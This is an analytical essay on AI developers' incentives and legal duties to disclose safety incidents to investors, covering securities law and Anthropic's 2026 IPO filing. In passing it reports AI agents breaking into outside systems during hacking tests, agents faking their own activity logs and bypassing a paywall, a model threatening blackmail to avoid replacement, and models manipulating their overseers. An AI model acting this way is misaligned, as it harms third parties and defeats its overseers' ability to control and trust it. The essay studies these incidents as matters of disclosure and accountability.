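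Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, described the earlier evidence as conflicting. They instead used short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall, as a sign of bad news that managers had not made public. Companies with more hidden bad news by this measure disclosed less bad news in their forecasts and 8-K reports. This supports the idea that managers hold bad news back, although short sellers can be wrong about a company.

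### Punishment for fraud and for pollution

A manager deciding whether to disclose an incident also has to guess how customers and investors will punish the company for it. Two studies led by Jonathan Karpoff suggest that the punishment depends heavily on who was hurt.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 cases that US authorities brought over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average as news of the misconduct came out. The researchers divided this loss into three parts:

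- **Correction:** 24.5% of the loss came from investors learning the company's true finances.
- **Legal penalties:** 8.8% came from expected fines and settlements.
- **Reputation:** 66.6% came from the expectation that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms in future.

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when it was caught, of which $2.71 was lost reputation. The researchers calculated the reputational loss as what remained after subtracting the correction and the legal penalties, so any error in those estimates changes the result. They had no data on companies that falsified their accounts and were never caught, so the study shows that getting caught is very expensive but cannot show whether fraud pays on average.

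*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found a very different result for companies that broke environmental laws. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, says the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The study measured how far share prices moved, beyond what wider market movements would explain, over two days around the first press report. Share prices fell by 1.69% on average after reports of an allegation. In the cases with known penalties, companies lost an average of 0.62% of their market value, while their legal penalties came to 2.26%. Expected penalties could therefore explain the whole fall, and the study found no reputational loss distinguishable from zero.

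Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. For more recent violations, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, an insignificant reputational loss. This strengthens the finding, although Wehrly worked on both studies.

The usual explanation is that fraud hurts people who deal with the company. Investors and lenders who were lied to will ask for better terms next time, and customers may worry that they are being misled too. Pollution mostly hurts neighbours, who may never have been customers and so have no business to take away.

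### When a model harms strangers

Most of the known victims in 2026, including Australia's Medicare portal and the companies that Gemini breached, were strangers to the developer in this sense. If investors treat such incidents like pollution, they will mark down a developer's shares by roughly the fines and damages they expect. Where the law imposes no penalty, investors may react little.

The comparison with pollution is imperfect, because customers learn almost nothing about the quality of a factory's paint from the fact that it polluted a river. When an AI developer's agent breaks into a stranger's systems, the harm is also evidence about the product, and a company that lets the same developer's agent log in to its own systems has reason to care. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that fraud damaged reputation more at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning promises that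 customers and suppliers take on trust. Anthropic, which presents itself as an unusually careful developer, depends on such promises more than most. It might therefore lose more business after an incident than a less safety-minded rival would after a similar one.

A report that a model got into a protected system by guessing shows poor control, but it also shows skill at hacking, which security firms pay for. Some customers may therefore count the break-in in the model's favor, so the news could raise or lower the developer's share price.

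### How the market took the Gemini break-ins

The Gemini case gives an early look at how investors respond. The Wall Street Journal published its story on Friday 18 September, and Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading that evening (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*). The next day, Holloway (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*, reported no reaction in the share price. But that was a Saturday, and the market had not yet had a normal day's trading since the story appeared. A German report, *Alphabet profitiert trotz KI-Sicherheitsdebatte* (2026), described the shares as rising despite the disclosure. It also covered a fine against Google for privacy violations, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

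This is thin evidence, but it fits the pollution studies better than the fraud studies. The victims were outsiders, and no large penalty was expected. Investors also did not seem to mind much that Google had kept quiet. A proper test would compare Alphabet's share price with the wider market over several trading days, and even then the effect might be too small to detect.

The attack on Hugging Face would have been a better test because it was far more serious, but OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded. The share prices of its investors, such as Microsoft, also depend on their other businesses. An incident at Anthropic could now produce a much clearer signal, because AI is its whole business.

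### Whether candour pays

A developer will probably have more incidents, and investors will remember how it handled the earlier ones. If it has announced its own failures promptly, they have some reason to believe it when it later says nothing serious has happened. This trust matters most to a company whose customers cannot inspect the product themselves. Prompt disclosure also lets the company give its own account first, which helps if a victim or contractor already knows about the incident.

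Disclosure can also bring lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators. Amir, Levi and Livne observed that lawsuits follow almost automatically once a company discloses a cyberattack. Staying silent avoids them only if nobody finds out, but managers can reasonably expect that for many incidents. Regulators scrutinized OpenAI after it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, although Hugging Face's own announcement might have led them to do so anyway.

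Disclosure may also help attackers, because a good incident report explains how an agent got past its controls, and they can use that explanation until the vulnerability is fixed. Competitors can use it to fix their own systems for free. This is a disadvantage for the developer, but the public benefits if rivals avoid the same mistake. Smith makes the general point that disclosing valuable business information can benefit others even when it hurts the company. A developer that considers only its own interests will therefore publish too few safety lessons.

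Disclosing bad news seems to be good business when the news is likely to come out anyway or when the harm falls on customers. Disclosure is harder to justify to shareholders when only the developer knows and the people harmed are not its customers. Outsiders are also least likely to learn about such cases in any other way.

A developer can try to get the benefits of both disclosure and silence by announcing small incidents and hiding large ones. Dye's model predicts that managers will disclose mildly bad news and withhold the worst. OpenAI's September list of six cases left out the Medicare breach, though this may be because OpenAI discloses incidents with an outside victim on a slower schedule. Either way, investors should not take a list of minor incidents as evidence that there was no major one.

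### When disclosure is a legal duty

Legal duties change these calculations, but managers still make them. Dye (2013) modeled companies that must disclose material information but can break the rule. He assumed that managers weigh the penalty and the chance of being caught. In his model, the decision also depends on how many shares investors are expected to buy while the company withholds the news. That matters for a company going public because it sells many shares at once.

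The wording of a duty to disclose also seems to affect how managers behave. In a follow-up to their work on cyberattacks, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant share trading by company insiders while they were keeping an attack secret. But managers were less likely to trade on the news where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where disclosure depended on their own judgement.

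## What securities law obliges a developer to tell investors

American securities law does not require a listed company to tell investors everything that matters to them. A company that learns its model has broken into someone else's network may lawfully say nothing the next day, even if the news would lower its share price.

A developer must disclose a fact if an SEC form or rule requires it, or if something the developer has already said would mislead investors without it. A company and its directors and staff also may not trade the company's shares while they hold important nonpublic information, until that information is disclosed. Nearly all of these duties cover only material facts, so a developer's lawyers usually start by asking whether the incident was material.

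### What makes a fact material

The Supreme Court set the test for whether a fact is material in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had to tell shareholders before a vote on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision, or would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test covering anything a shareholder *might* find important, because Justice Thurgood Marshall feared that companies would bury shareholders in trivia.

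Regulators can cite this opinion to support requiring more disclosure or less. In its rule on cybersecurity incidents, the SEC (2023) quoted the line that companies should resolve doubts in favour of investors. When the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of the disclosure rules in January 2026, he instead cited Marshall's warning about trivia (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

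In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to decide whether a possible future event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Basic had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The Court gave no formula, but multiplying probability by magnitude is a reasonable first approximation. The figures below are invented and assume a developer worth $400 billion.

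| Invented event | Chance | Shareholders' loss if it happens | Expected loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses a pending lawsuit | 50% | $12 billion | $6 billion | 1.5% |
| A catastrophe destroys the company (low estimate) | 0.1% | $400 billion | $400 million | 0.1% |
| A catastrophe destroys the company (high estimate) | 2% | $400 billion | $8 billion | 2% |

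The catastrophe matters far less than the lawsuit under the low estimate, but more under the high one. In a merger case, a judge can estimate how likely the deal was from board resolutions and instructions to bankers. No comparable record exists for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so two honest managers could pick estimates that differ by a factor of twenty and reach opposite conclusions about disclosure.

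The method also leaves out most of the harm, because materiality depends on shareholders' expected loss, and shareholders cannot lose more than their investment. If the hypothetical catastrophe did $8 trillion of damage, its expected cost to the world on the low estimate would be $8 billion, but only $400 million of that would fall on the company's shareholders.

A near miss is even harder to fit into disclosure rules. Suppose an incident shows that the chance of catastrophe is 0.3% rather than 0.1%. Most people would want to know that the danger has tripled, but the expected loss to shareholders has grown by only $800 million, or 0.2% of the company's value, and share prices often move more than that on a day without news.

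*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is a better precedent for investors. Matrixx had received a handful of reports that its cold remedy, Zicam, had caused users to lose their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a reasonable investor may care about a plausible danger in a product before anybody has proved it. The reports also concerned a product that brought in about 70% of Matrixx's sales. A few alarming incidents could similarly be material at Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, but immaterial at Alphabet.

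Courts apply no fixed percentage threshold for materiality. The SEC likewise said that a hacking incident can be material because it damages a company's reputation, even if nobody can quantify the damage. But a company can argue that the total mix of information available to investors already included the danger. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's registration statement, including a warning of existential risks to humanity. An investor who bought shares after reading that could hardly claim to be surprised that AI is dangerous, but could still reasonably say they did not know about a particular break-in.

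### The items that can reach an incident

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, and it has no item on AI safety. It had no item on hacking in 2011, when SEC staff first advised that more general items could still oblige a company to disclose an attack. The SEC (2018) repeated and extended this advice in formal guidance. In 2023 it adopted a specific rule, partly because companies were still disclosing too little. The rules for AI safety incidents are roughly where those for hacking were in 2011, and a few general items may apply.

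**Risk factors (Item 105).** A company must explain the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky, and disclose any material changes to them in its quarterly reports. The item covers risks, so a company can often comply without mentioning a past event.

Item 303 requires managers to discuss known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. An incident would come under this item if, for example, it led the developer to postpone an important model or led large customers to suspend their contracts. The item does not cover problems that managers have not noticed.

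**Legal proceedings (Item 103).** A company must describe important pending lawsuits and any it knows a government authority is considering bringing. It may leave out a claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year). Alphabet had more than $160 billion of current assets at the end of 2024, so it could have left out a claim for $16 billion.

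Item 103 is much stricter about pollution. A company must report an environmental case to which a government is a party unless it reasonably expects a penalty below $300,000, or below a somewhat higher threshold that the company chooses and discloses. By contrast, a developer fined $1 million under California's AI safety law would have to report the fine only if it, or the events behind it, were material. The SEC could apply the pollution rule to AI safety cases, and investors would then learn of penalties above the threshold without any dispute over whether they were material.

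Item 307 requires managers to report whether the company's disclosure controls are effective, meaning its procedures for getting information to the people who decide what to disclose. This requirement matters when engineers see warning signs that managers do not hear about or do not understand, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. A listed company in that position might have had inadequate controls even if it breached no duty to announce the warning signs.

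### Silence and half-truths

A company that ignores one of these items can still have a defence when its shareholders sue. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to apply from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell 41%.

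An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities, arguing that Item 303 had obliged Macquarie to discuss the limit. The Supreme Court unanimously held that failing to make a required disclosure is not enough to violate the relevant part of the rule. That part prohibits false statements and half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out something critical. It does not prohibit pure omissions, where the company says nothing on the subject. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

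Google's seven weeks of silence about the Gemini break-ins would probably count as a pure omission. If Alphabet had assured investors during those weeks that it tested its models in sealed environments, the silence would have made that assurance a half-truth. Rule 10b-5 also covers statements outside SEC filings, so a system card or a blog post can support a claim if investors could be expected to rely on it. A developer that publishes a detailed account of its safeguards therefore gives shareholders more statements to challenge in court than one that publishes nothing, which could discourage developers from publishing more about safety.

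*Macquarie* limits only private lawsuits. The SEC can still act against a company that omits information that Item 303 requires, and investors can sue if the omission makes something else in the report misleading.

Companies can withhold much less when they sell new shares under a registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes them liable if the statement omits a material fact that the rules required. Buyers can therefore base a Section 11 claim on Item 303 without identifying a half-truth, and *Macquarie* did not change that. The statement must be complete on the day it takes effect, which for Anthropic was in November 2026, after incidents that summer. Section 11 does not cover what happens after that date unless the company sells more shares under a new or updated statement.

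### Warning of a risk that has already happened

The closest precedent for a hidden safety incident also involves Alphabet. In March 2018, Google found and fixed a bug in its social network Google+ that had let outside app developers see users' private profile data for about three years. Google's logs went back only two weeks, so it could not tell how many people the bug had affected, but it estimated that up to 500,000 accounts had been exposed. Staff wrote a memo warning that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and invite comparison with Facebook, which was then facing the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused personal data. According to the shareholders who later sued, senior managers read the memo and decided not to disclose the bug.

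Alphabet had warned in its annual report that privacy and security problems could harm its reputation and business. In its quarterly reports in April and July 2018, it told investors that there had been no material changes to its risk factors. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October, and Google announced the same day that it would close the consumer version of Google+. Alphabet's share price fell after the revelation.

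In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed part of the shareholders' case to go ahead. It held that a company can mislead investors by saying that something "could" happen that the company knows has already happened. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before it filed the reports. The court rejected that argument because the harm to Google's reputation and the attention of regulators were still to come. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, before a jury could decide whether it had misled anyone.

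Newspapers uncovered both the Google+ bug and the Gemini break-ins after Google had known about them for weeks or months. But the Google+ bug exposed Google's own users, whose personal data its business depends on, and the memo suggested that staff understood the danger. Gemini broke into third parties' systems, and Google gave a reason for considering the matter minor. A court might well find the break-ins immaterial, in which case a general warning about AI risks would not have been misleading.

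Judges also disagree about how far this precedent should go. After the Ninth Circuit ruled against it, Facebook told the Supreme Court that reasonable investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not assurances about the past. The Court heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's stricter reading therefore still applies in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Some courts elsewhere have been more lenient toward companies.

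### The 8-K rule, applied to a model that breaks in somewhere else

The SEC's 2023 rule comes closest to requiring companies to report incidents promptly. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a listed company must report a material "cybersecurity incident" within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC wrote the rule for companies that suffer attacks, and the definition in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, still in force in mid-2026, fits poorly when a company causes an attack, such as when its AI agents break into computer systems.

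| Words of the definition | Gemini's break-ins | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, had OpenAI been listed |
|---|---|---|
| "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences" | Probably met: the three companies had not consented | Met |
| "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" | Probably met: Google or its contractor ran the test | Met |
| "that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" | Met for the three companies | Met |
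| "of a registrant's information systems or any information residing therein" | Probably not met: the systems belonged to others | Probably met: the agents also got past OpenAI's own controls |

The SEC explained that an accident generally counts as unauthorised, so it would not help Google much to argue that it had authorised Gemini to hack and that the model merely chose the wrong target. The rule also covers systems that a company "used" as well as those it owns, because the SEC did not want companies to avoid the rule by hiring contractors. A break-in that started in Irregular's test environment could therefore still have been "conducted through" Google's systems.

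The last phrase of the definition is the obstacle. The law firm Hunton, in *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*, reads the whole definition as depending on danger to the company's own systems. Gemini did not endanger Google's systems, and it did not even break out of its test, because Irregular had mistakenly left the internet connection open.

A developer probably would not have to report an incident under Item 1.05 just because the victim is also a listed company. The definition refers to "a registrant's" systems, not "the registrant's", so read literally it includes the victim's systems. But Item 1.05 covers incidents that the reporting company experiences, and the SEC measures their importance by the effect on that company.

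OpenAI's case would have been different because its agents compromised the integrity of its own systems and records before they harmed anyone else. They reached the internet without permission and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI was also a customer of Hugging Face and at first worried about its own data there, so Hugging Face's platform might count as one of the systems it "used". The Medicare breach looks more like the Gemini case, since the portal belonged to Australia and held nothing of OpenAI's.

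The rule's definition therefore has little to do with danger. It may cover a model that escapes a secure test and does no damage outside, but not one that has an open connection and breaks into a hospital.

### When the 8-K rule does apply

A company must report an incident that meets the definition only if the incident is material to the company. Lost customers, a damaged reputation and possible lawsuits or investigations all count toward materiality, so harm to people outside the company can matter indirectly. A company need not add up unrelated minor incidents, because the SEC dropped a proposal to require that, but a "series of related" incidents can count as one. Several break-ins caused by the same contractor's mistake would plausibly qualify.

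The four days run from the day the company decides that the incident is material, not the day it discovers the incident. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include putting off a board committee's meeting and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time. If OpenAI had been listed and had judged the Hugging Face attack material on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the breach, its report would have been due on 24 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

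The US Attorney General can postpone a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days at first and reach 120 days in extraordinary cases. A developer could reasonably ask for a delay if its report would reveal a weakness that other people's agents could exploit.

Investors would learn little about the cause from the report itself. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but it may withhold technical details that would hinder its response. The SEC also dropped proposed requirements to disclose whether the company had fixed the problem and whether data had been compromised. If the company never files the report, shareholders generally cannot sue for fraud over that omission alone, though the SEC can act.

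A listed company whose systems are broken into has a clearer duty than the developer. If any of the three companies that Gemini entered was listed, the break-in was a cybersecurity incident for that company, which had to decide whether the incident was material. The SEC accepted that two companies involved in the same incident may have to report at different times, or only one may have to. The first official account of a developer's incident may therefore appear in another company's filing, which may not name the developer.

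A company can voluntarily file an 8-K under Item 8.01 for any event it thinks shareholders should know about. Investors therefore need a better definition of what must be reported only for developers that would not disclose incidents voluntarily.

### Rules that may shrink

The SEC is moving towards fewer required disclosures, but the existing rules apply until changes are final. In 2025, industry groups petitioned it to abolish Item 1.05, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects the public's letters on the petition. In September, the National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* predicted a wider proposal that might cover risk factors, litigation and cybersecurity. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), SEC staff were reviewing Regulation S-K line by line in late November, and final versions of some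 earlier proposals were due in early 2027.

One of those proposals would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* explains that the half-yearly report would require the same information as the quarterly one. Under the proposal, investors could learn of a summer incident much later. Google heard about its break-ins at the end of July. Under the current rules, its next quarterly report covers July to September and comes out in the autumn. A company that reported twice a year could wait for its annual report, early the following year.

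Another proposal would give newly listed companies lighter duties for at least five years. The fullest duties now apply to companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares and at least a year of reporting. Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to raise these thresholds to $2 billion and 60 months. Anthropic and SpaceX would not meet the second threshold until 2031, whatever their size. Most of the relief concerns executives' pay and auditors' work. But the smallest listed companies can already leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports, and investors in a new AI company should check whether the final rule extends that exemption to newly listed companies.

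Some cuts to disclosure might help readers, because ninety pages of warnings can hide the few that matter. Atkins has a point about immaterial information. But a narrower focus on materiality would not give investors more information about incidents that mainly harm people outside the company, which are the incidents they hear least about now.

### The duty to publish in Hong Kong and Europe

Since 2013, a company listed in Hong Kong has had to publish inside information as soon as reasonably practicable after one of its officers learns of it. Inside information is specific information about the company that the people likely to trade its shares do not generally know, and that would probably have a material effect on the share price if they did. The company may withhold it in a few cases, such as when it is a trade secret or part of an unfinished negotiation and can be kept confidential.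 A company that breaks the rule, and directors who are at fault, can each be fined up to HK$8 million.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation imposes a similar duty on companies listed there. They must publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns them. They may delay only if they meet certain conditions, such as having a legitimate interest in waiting and being able to keep the information confidential.

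Under these rules, Zhipu or MiniMax would have to decide whether to disclose a model's break-in by asking whether the news would move its share price. It could not stay silent on the grounds that the break-in harmed somebody else's system and so fell outside a definition. This test is much better for investors, but many incidents would still go undisclosed. Alphabet's shares barely moved when the Gemini story appeared, so a Hong Kong rule would probably not have forced Google to publish either. An incident at a small company that sells only AI models is more likely to move the share price enough to require disclosure.

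Foreign companies that also list in the United States must report to the SEC any material cybersecurity incident they have publicised abroad. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), trade groups ask for any changes to the American rules to apply to these companies too.

The contrast with America is a little less sharp than it appears from the statutes. Nasdaq, where Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta are all listed, requires companies to promptly disclose material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares, except in unusual circumstances. The wording is close to the Hong Kong duty, but the rule is a condition of listing. The exchange enforces it by halting trading or, ultimately, delisting the company, and a stock exchange has little desire to expel its largest customers. Shareholders generally cannot sue under the rule.

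### What still binds a private company

While OpenAI remains private, it doesn't have to file 8-Ks, publish risk factors or meet Nasdaq's disclosure rules. But Rule 10b-5 covers private shares as well as listed ones. In 2018, the SEC accused the private blood-testing company Theranos of raising more than $700 million with false claims about its technology. A developer would risk a similar accusation if it told private investors that its agents had never left their test environment when it knew they had.

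Private investors have less protection when a company stays silent. Section 11 does not apply, because a private sale has no registration statement, and *Macquarie* makes it hard to sue over a subject the company never mentioned. A large investor can protect itself by asking direct questions and having the answers written into the contract as promises. If the company falsely promises that it has had no undisclosed serious incidents, it has breached the contract and may also have committed fraud.

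Employees rarely have that bargaining power, but a private company that sells them more than $10 million of shares in a year under the usual exemption must give them its accounts and a description of the risks.

Employees can also know more than the outside investors who buy their shares in a tender offer like the one OpenAI was preparing. An engineer who knows about a serious, undisclosed incident and sells without telling the buyer may be committing insider trading. The company has the same problem if it buys the shares itself, since it must then disclose what it knows or stay out of the deal. A private developer that has had a material incident therefore has a strong legal reason to tell the buyers and sellers before the offer closes, although it can do so in confidential documents.

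## What prospectuses and annual reports say, and who checks them

Anthropic published a registration statement on 26 October 2026. It runs to 335 pages, 93 of them risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Most of those 93 pages cover what might happen, so an investor looking for safety incidents will learn more from the much shorter passages about events that had already occurred.

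### The incidents in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic gave the most detail about a series of break-ins during tests of its models' hacking skills. A testing partner had mistakenly left four models connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access, and the models got into real outside systems. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* summarised what the company told investors. The sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one, an early model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had notified the affected parties and had found no evidence that the models coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. It then suspended some tests and some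 of its riskier training environments.

These failures are most likely the ones Anthropic had already announced, three breaches on 30 July and a fourth case in September, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated news report, called them previously undisclosed. Because they now appear in a registration statement, buyers of Anthropic's shares can sue if the account is false. Anthropic did not identify the outside parties affected, so investors cannot ask them for their side.

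A configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why one of them, given a task it could not complete, kept going until it controlled part of a stranger's system. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relayed a critic's complaint that Anthropic also blamed misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's risk report seems to treat the incidents as evidence about the models themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its figure for misalignment in that report and cited the incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason. Investors should therefore read the risk report alongside the prospectus.

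Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new flagship model for more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the delay themselves, and it matters to shareholders because, as Anthropic warned, pauses can postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

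Investors can test how complete the filing is by searching it for incidents that Anthropic has described elsewhere. The Next Web chose one from the risk report. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered, after an outside tip, that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data. The company could reasonably have judged the incident immaterial and left it out of the prospectus, but a reader interested in safety would want to know about it.

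A prospectus also goes out of date quickly. On 25 October, the day before the filing became public, Anthropic announced that Claude had bypassed a paywall and accessed voter counts from the state of Georgia without human authorisation. The counts were public totals, so the harm was small. If the incident had been material, the company would have had to add it to the prospectus before the registration statement took effect in November.

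### Warnings that may describe the past

Two news outlets disagreed about whether the same passage of the filing described something that had already happened. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reported that some of the models had already engaged in "behavior resembling blackmail". International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* described the passage as a warning about future systems and said Anthropic was not alleging such behaviour by Claude today.

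Anthropic had already seen this behaviour in a test. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described an invented scenario in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair so that he would not replace it. Alphabet got into legal trouble over the Google+ bug because it warned of a risk that had already occurred. Anthropic's position is much safer because it had published the test result, but someone who reads only the prospectus may still think the behaviour had never been observed.

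The table separates past events from warnings on the five subjects that matter most here. It draws on quotations and summaries in the reports above, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors had happened | What it warned could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | Models, including its own, tried to manipulate the systems that evaluate or oversee them | Hidden misbehaviour could undermine safety research, and the company could become less able to measure it |
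| Unauthorised access | Four models entered outside systems | Agents could delete data or make payments before anyone can intervene |
| Misuse | Attackers used AI in high-profile cyberattacks | People could get help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Self-accelerating research | Models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its research | Flaws could pass from one model to the next, and the company might notice a speed-up only afterwards |
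| Catastrophe | People inside and outside the company raised the concern | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

Anthropic was more specific about the limits of its own knowledge. It acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models, inside or outside the company, and can miss subtle misbehaviour. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic also wrote, in an earlier confidential draft, that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can prove. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quoted the company's warning that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it.

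With these admissions, Anthropic has now told investors in writing that it may not know about a problem. Under Dye's model of disclosure, if the company reports no incidents next year, investors should be somewhat less reassured, and also slower to conclude that managers are hiding something.

The filing contains few firm promises. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic used the term "Company Purpose", meaning its aim of developing AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times, but added that it could not assure investors of achieving it. Mowshowitz found only one step towards slowing AI development that Anthropic would take without its competitors, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Lawyers have good reason to keep promises out of a prospectus, since a broken one can be grounds for a lawsuit. The Responsible Scaling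 Policy contains more commitments, but Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes.

Investors in Anthropic are also funding one of the dangers in the table. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's main plan is to have its models speed up the building of better models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its abilities could outpace safety. The warning is more credible because a company rarely overstates a danger in its own business plan. But because the danger is part of the plan, shareholders who want higher returns may not want the company to reduce it.

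### Filings by the other developers

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of the risk sections in several technology companies' IPO filings. Anthropic's had about 69,800 words and Meta's 15,600, but Meta went public fourteen years earlier, in 2012, as a social network, which limits the comparison. Length is also a poor measure of danger, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came second with 50,400 words, and few people think quantum computers threaten human survival. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks.

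SpaceX is a closer comparison because it owns xAI and went public in the same year. It gave 38 of 277 pages to risk factors, or about 14%, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's share was about 28%. SpaceX also had to warn about rockets, satellites and a social network in those 38 pages, which left much less room for xAI's models than Anthropic had for Claude. A shorter section can still be better if it describes actual incidents, so counting those is a more useful first step than comparing length.

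Established companies tend to be briefer still about AI. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft warned that AI could produce harmful or inaccurate material, infringe other people's rights, and lead to lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Ordinary products carry these risks too, though AI can go wrong in unusually many ways. Alphabet and Meta published their next annual reports in early 2026, before the summer's break-ins, so the first annual reports in which either company could describe the break-ins are due in early 2027.

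General warnings about AI are now common in American companies' annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, most often in connection with legal trouble or competition. The researchers found that many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing about the risk. Most of these companies buy AI rather than build it, but the result suggests that more disclosure does not necessarily bring more information.

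### Investors' losses and everyone else's

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had covered AI's risks to its shareholders but left out the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposed a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which the company would have to state, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He noted that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills.

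But a prospectus is meant to inform the people buying the shares. Chakravorti accepts much of this, since he traces the prospectus to the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. Some of his examples of what Anthropic left out are weak. Anthropic's investors would not expect to read about a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm or Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. These examples come from a register of AI harms he created, which he has some interest in persuading others to use.

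But he makes a good point about public benefit corporations. Delaware law already requires them to report periodically to shareholders on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He writes that Anthropic's reports describe its efforts rather than the results. The company could turn these reports into something like a public risk statement without any change in the law. They could include near misses even when the sums involved are too small to matter to investors.

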